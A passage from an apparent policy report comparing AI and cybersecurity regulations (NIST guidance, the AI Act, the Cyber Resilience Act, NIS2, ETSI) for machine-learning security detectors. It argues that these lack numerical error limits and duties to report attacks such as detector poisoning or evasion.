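| *AI Data Security*, 2025 | Voluntary | Origin and integrity of data | Protection of stored data | Checks for drift |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Required for US federal services | Fixed false match rate; tests with fakes | Limited attempts; biometrics only with a device | Regular evaluation of the service |
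| AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Declared accuracy; resilience to attack | Resistance to unauthorised changes | Detection of attacks, where appropriate |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law for products, mainly from December 2027 | No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Protection against unauthorised access | Records of relevant activity |

### Missing numbers

Of these documents, only NIST's identity guidelines set a numerical error limit, and that limit applies only to biometrics. None sets a minimum detection rate for an intrusion detector, a maximum false alarm rate or a maximum success rate for altered traffic.

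A single limit for all detectors would be hard to justify. A false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alerts a day at a company with a million daily events, but ten at a company with 10,000. A limit on evasion would also need to specify the attack, since in Alatawi's tests the same defence could stop most traffic altered by one method and almost none altered by another.

NIST's outline avoids the problem by letting each organisation define its own quality measures, but a company could then set its limit just below what its current model achieves. Regulators could instead require companies to publish their limits and justify them with their own alert volumes and losses. Publishing exact thresholds would help attackers, so companies might have to give those only to an auditor.

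### Missing duties to report attacks

Some laws require organisations to report incidents, but the duty usually depends on the harm. Under NIS2, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, such as one that severely disrupts its services. Under the GDPR, it has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data that is likely to put people at risk. The AI Act requires reporting when a high-risk system is involved in a serious incident, such as a death or major disruption to infrastructure.

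Suppose a company discovers that an intruder has been poisoning its detector for three months but hasn't yet stolen anything. If no personal data was involved and no service stopped, the company might not have to report this under any of these laws, and other companies with the same detector would then get no warning.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to filling this gap. It requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, a duty it set to begin in September 2026. Its definition of a vulnerability is broad enough that a reliable way to deceive a malware scanner could count. The public database of software flaws similarly lists the leaked scores in Proofpoint's email filter. However, a vendor could argue that one misclassified file is an ordinary error, and the boundary between an error and a vulnerability is unclear. Manufacturers may also never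 hear about attacks that customers keep secret.

ETSI requires organisations to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4) and prepare an incident plan (5.2.2-5). Developers must also tell operators about threats they can't resolve (5.1.3-2). None of these duties creates a shared record of attacks. NIST is planning guidance on this subject, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST's road map, IR 8621, includes plans to update its incident-response guide and study how organisations should log, share and report attacks on AI systems.
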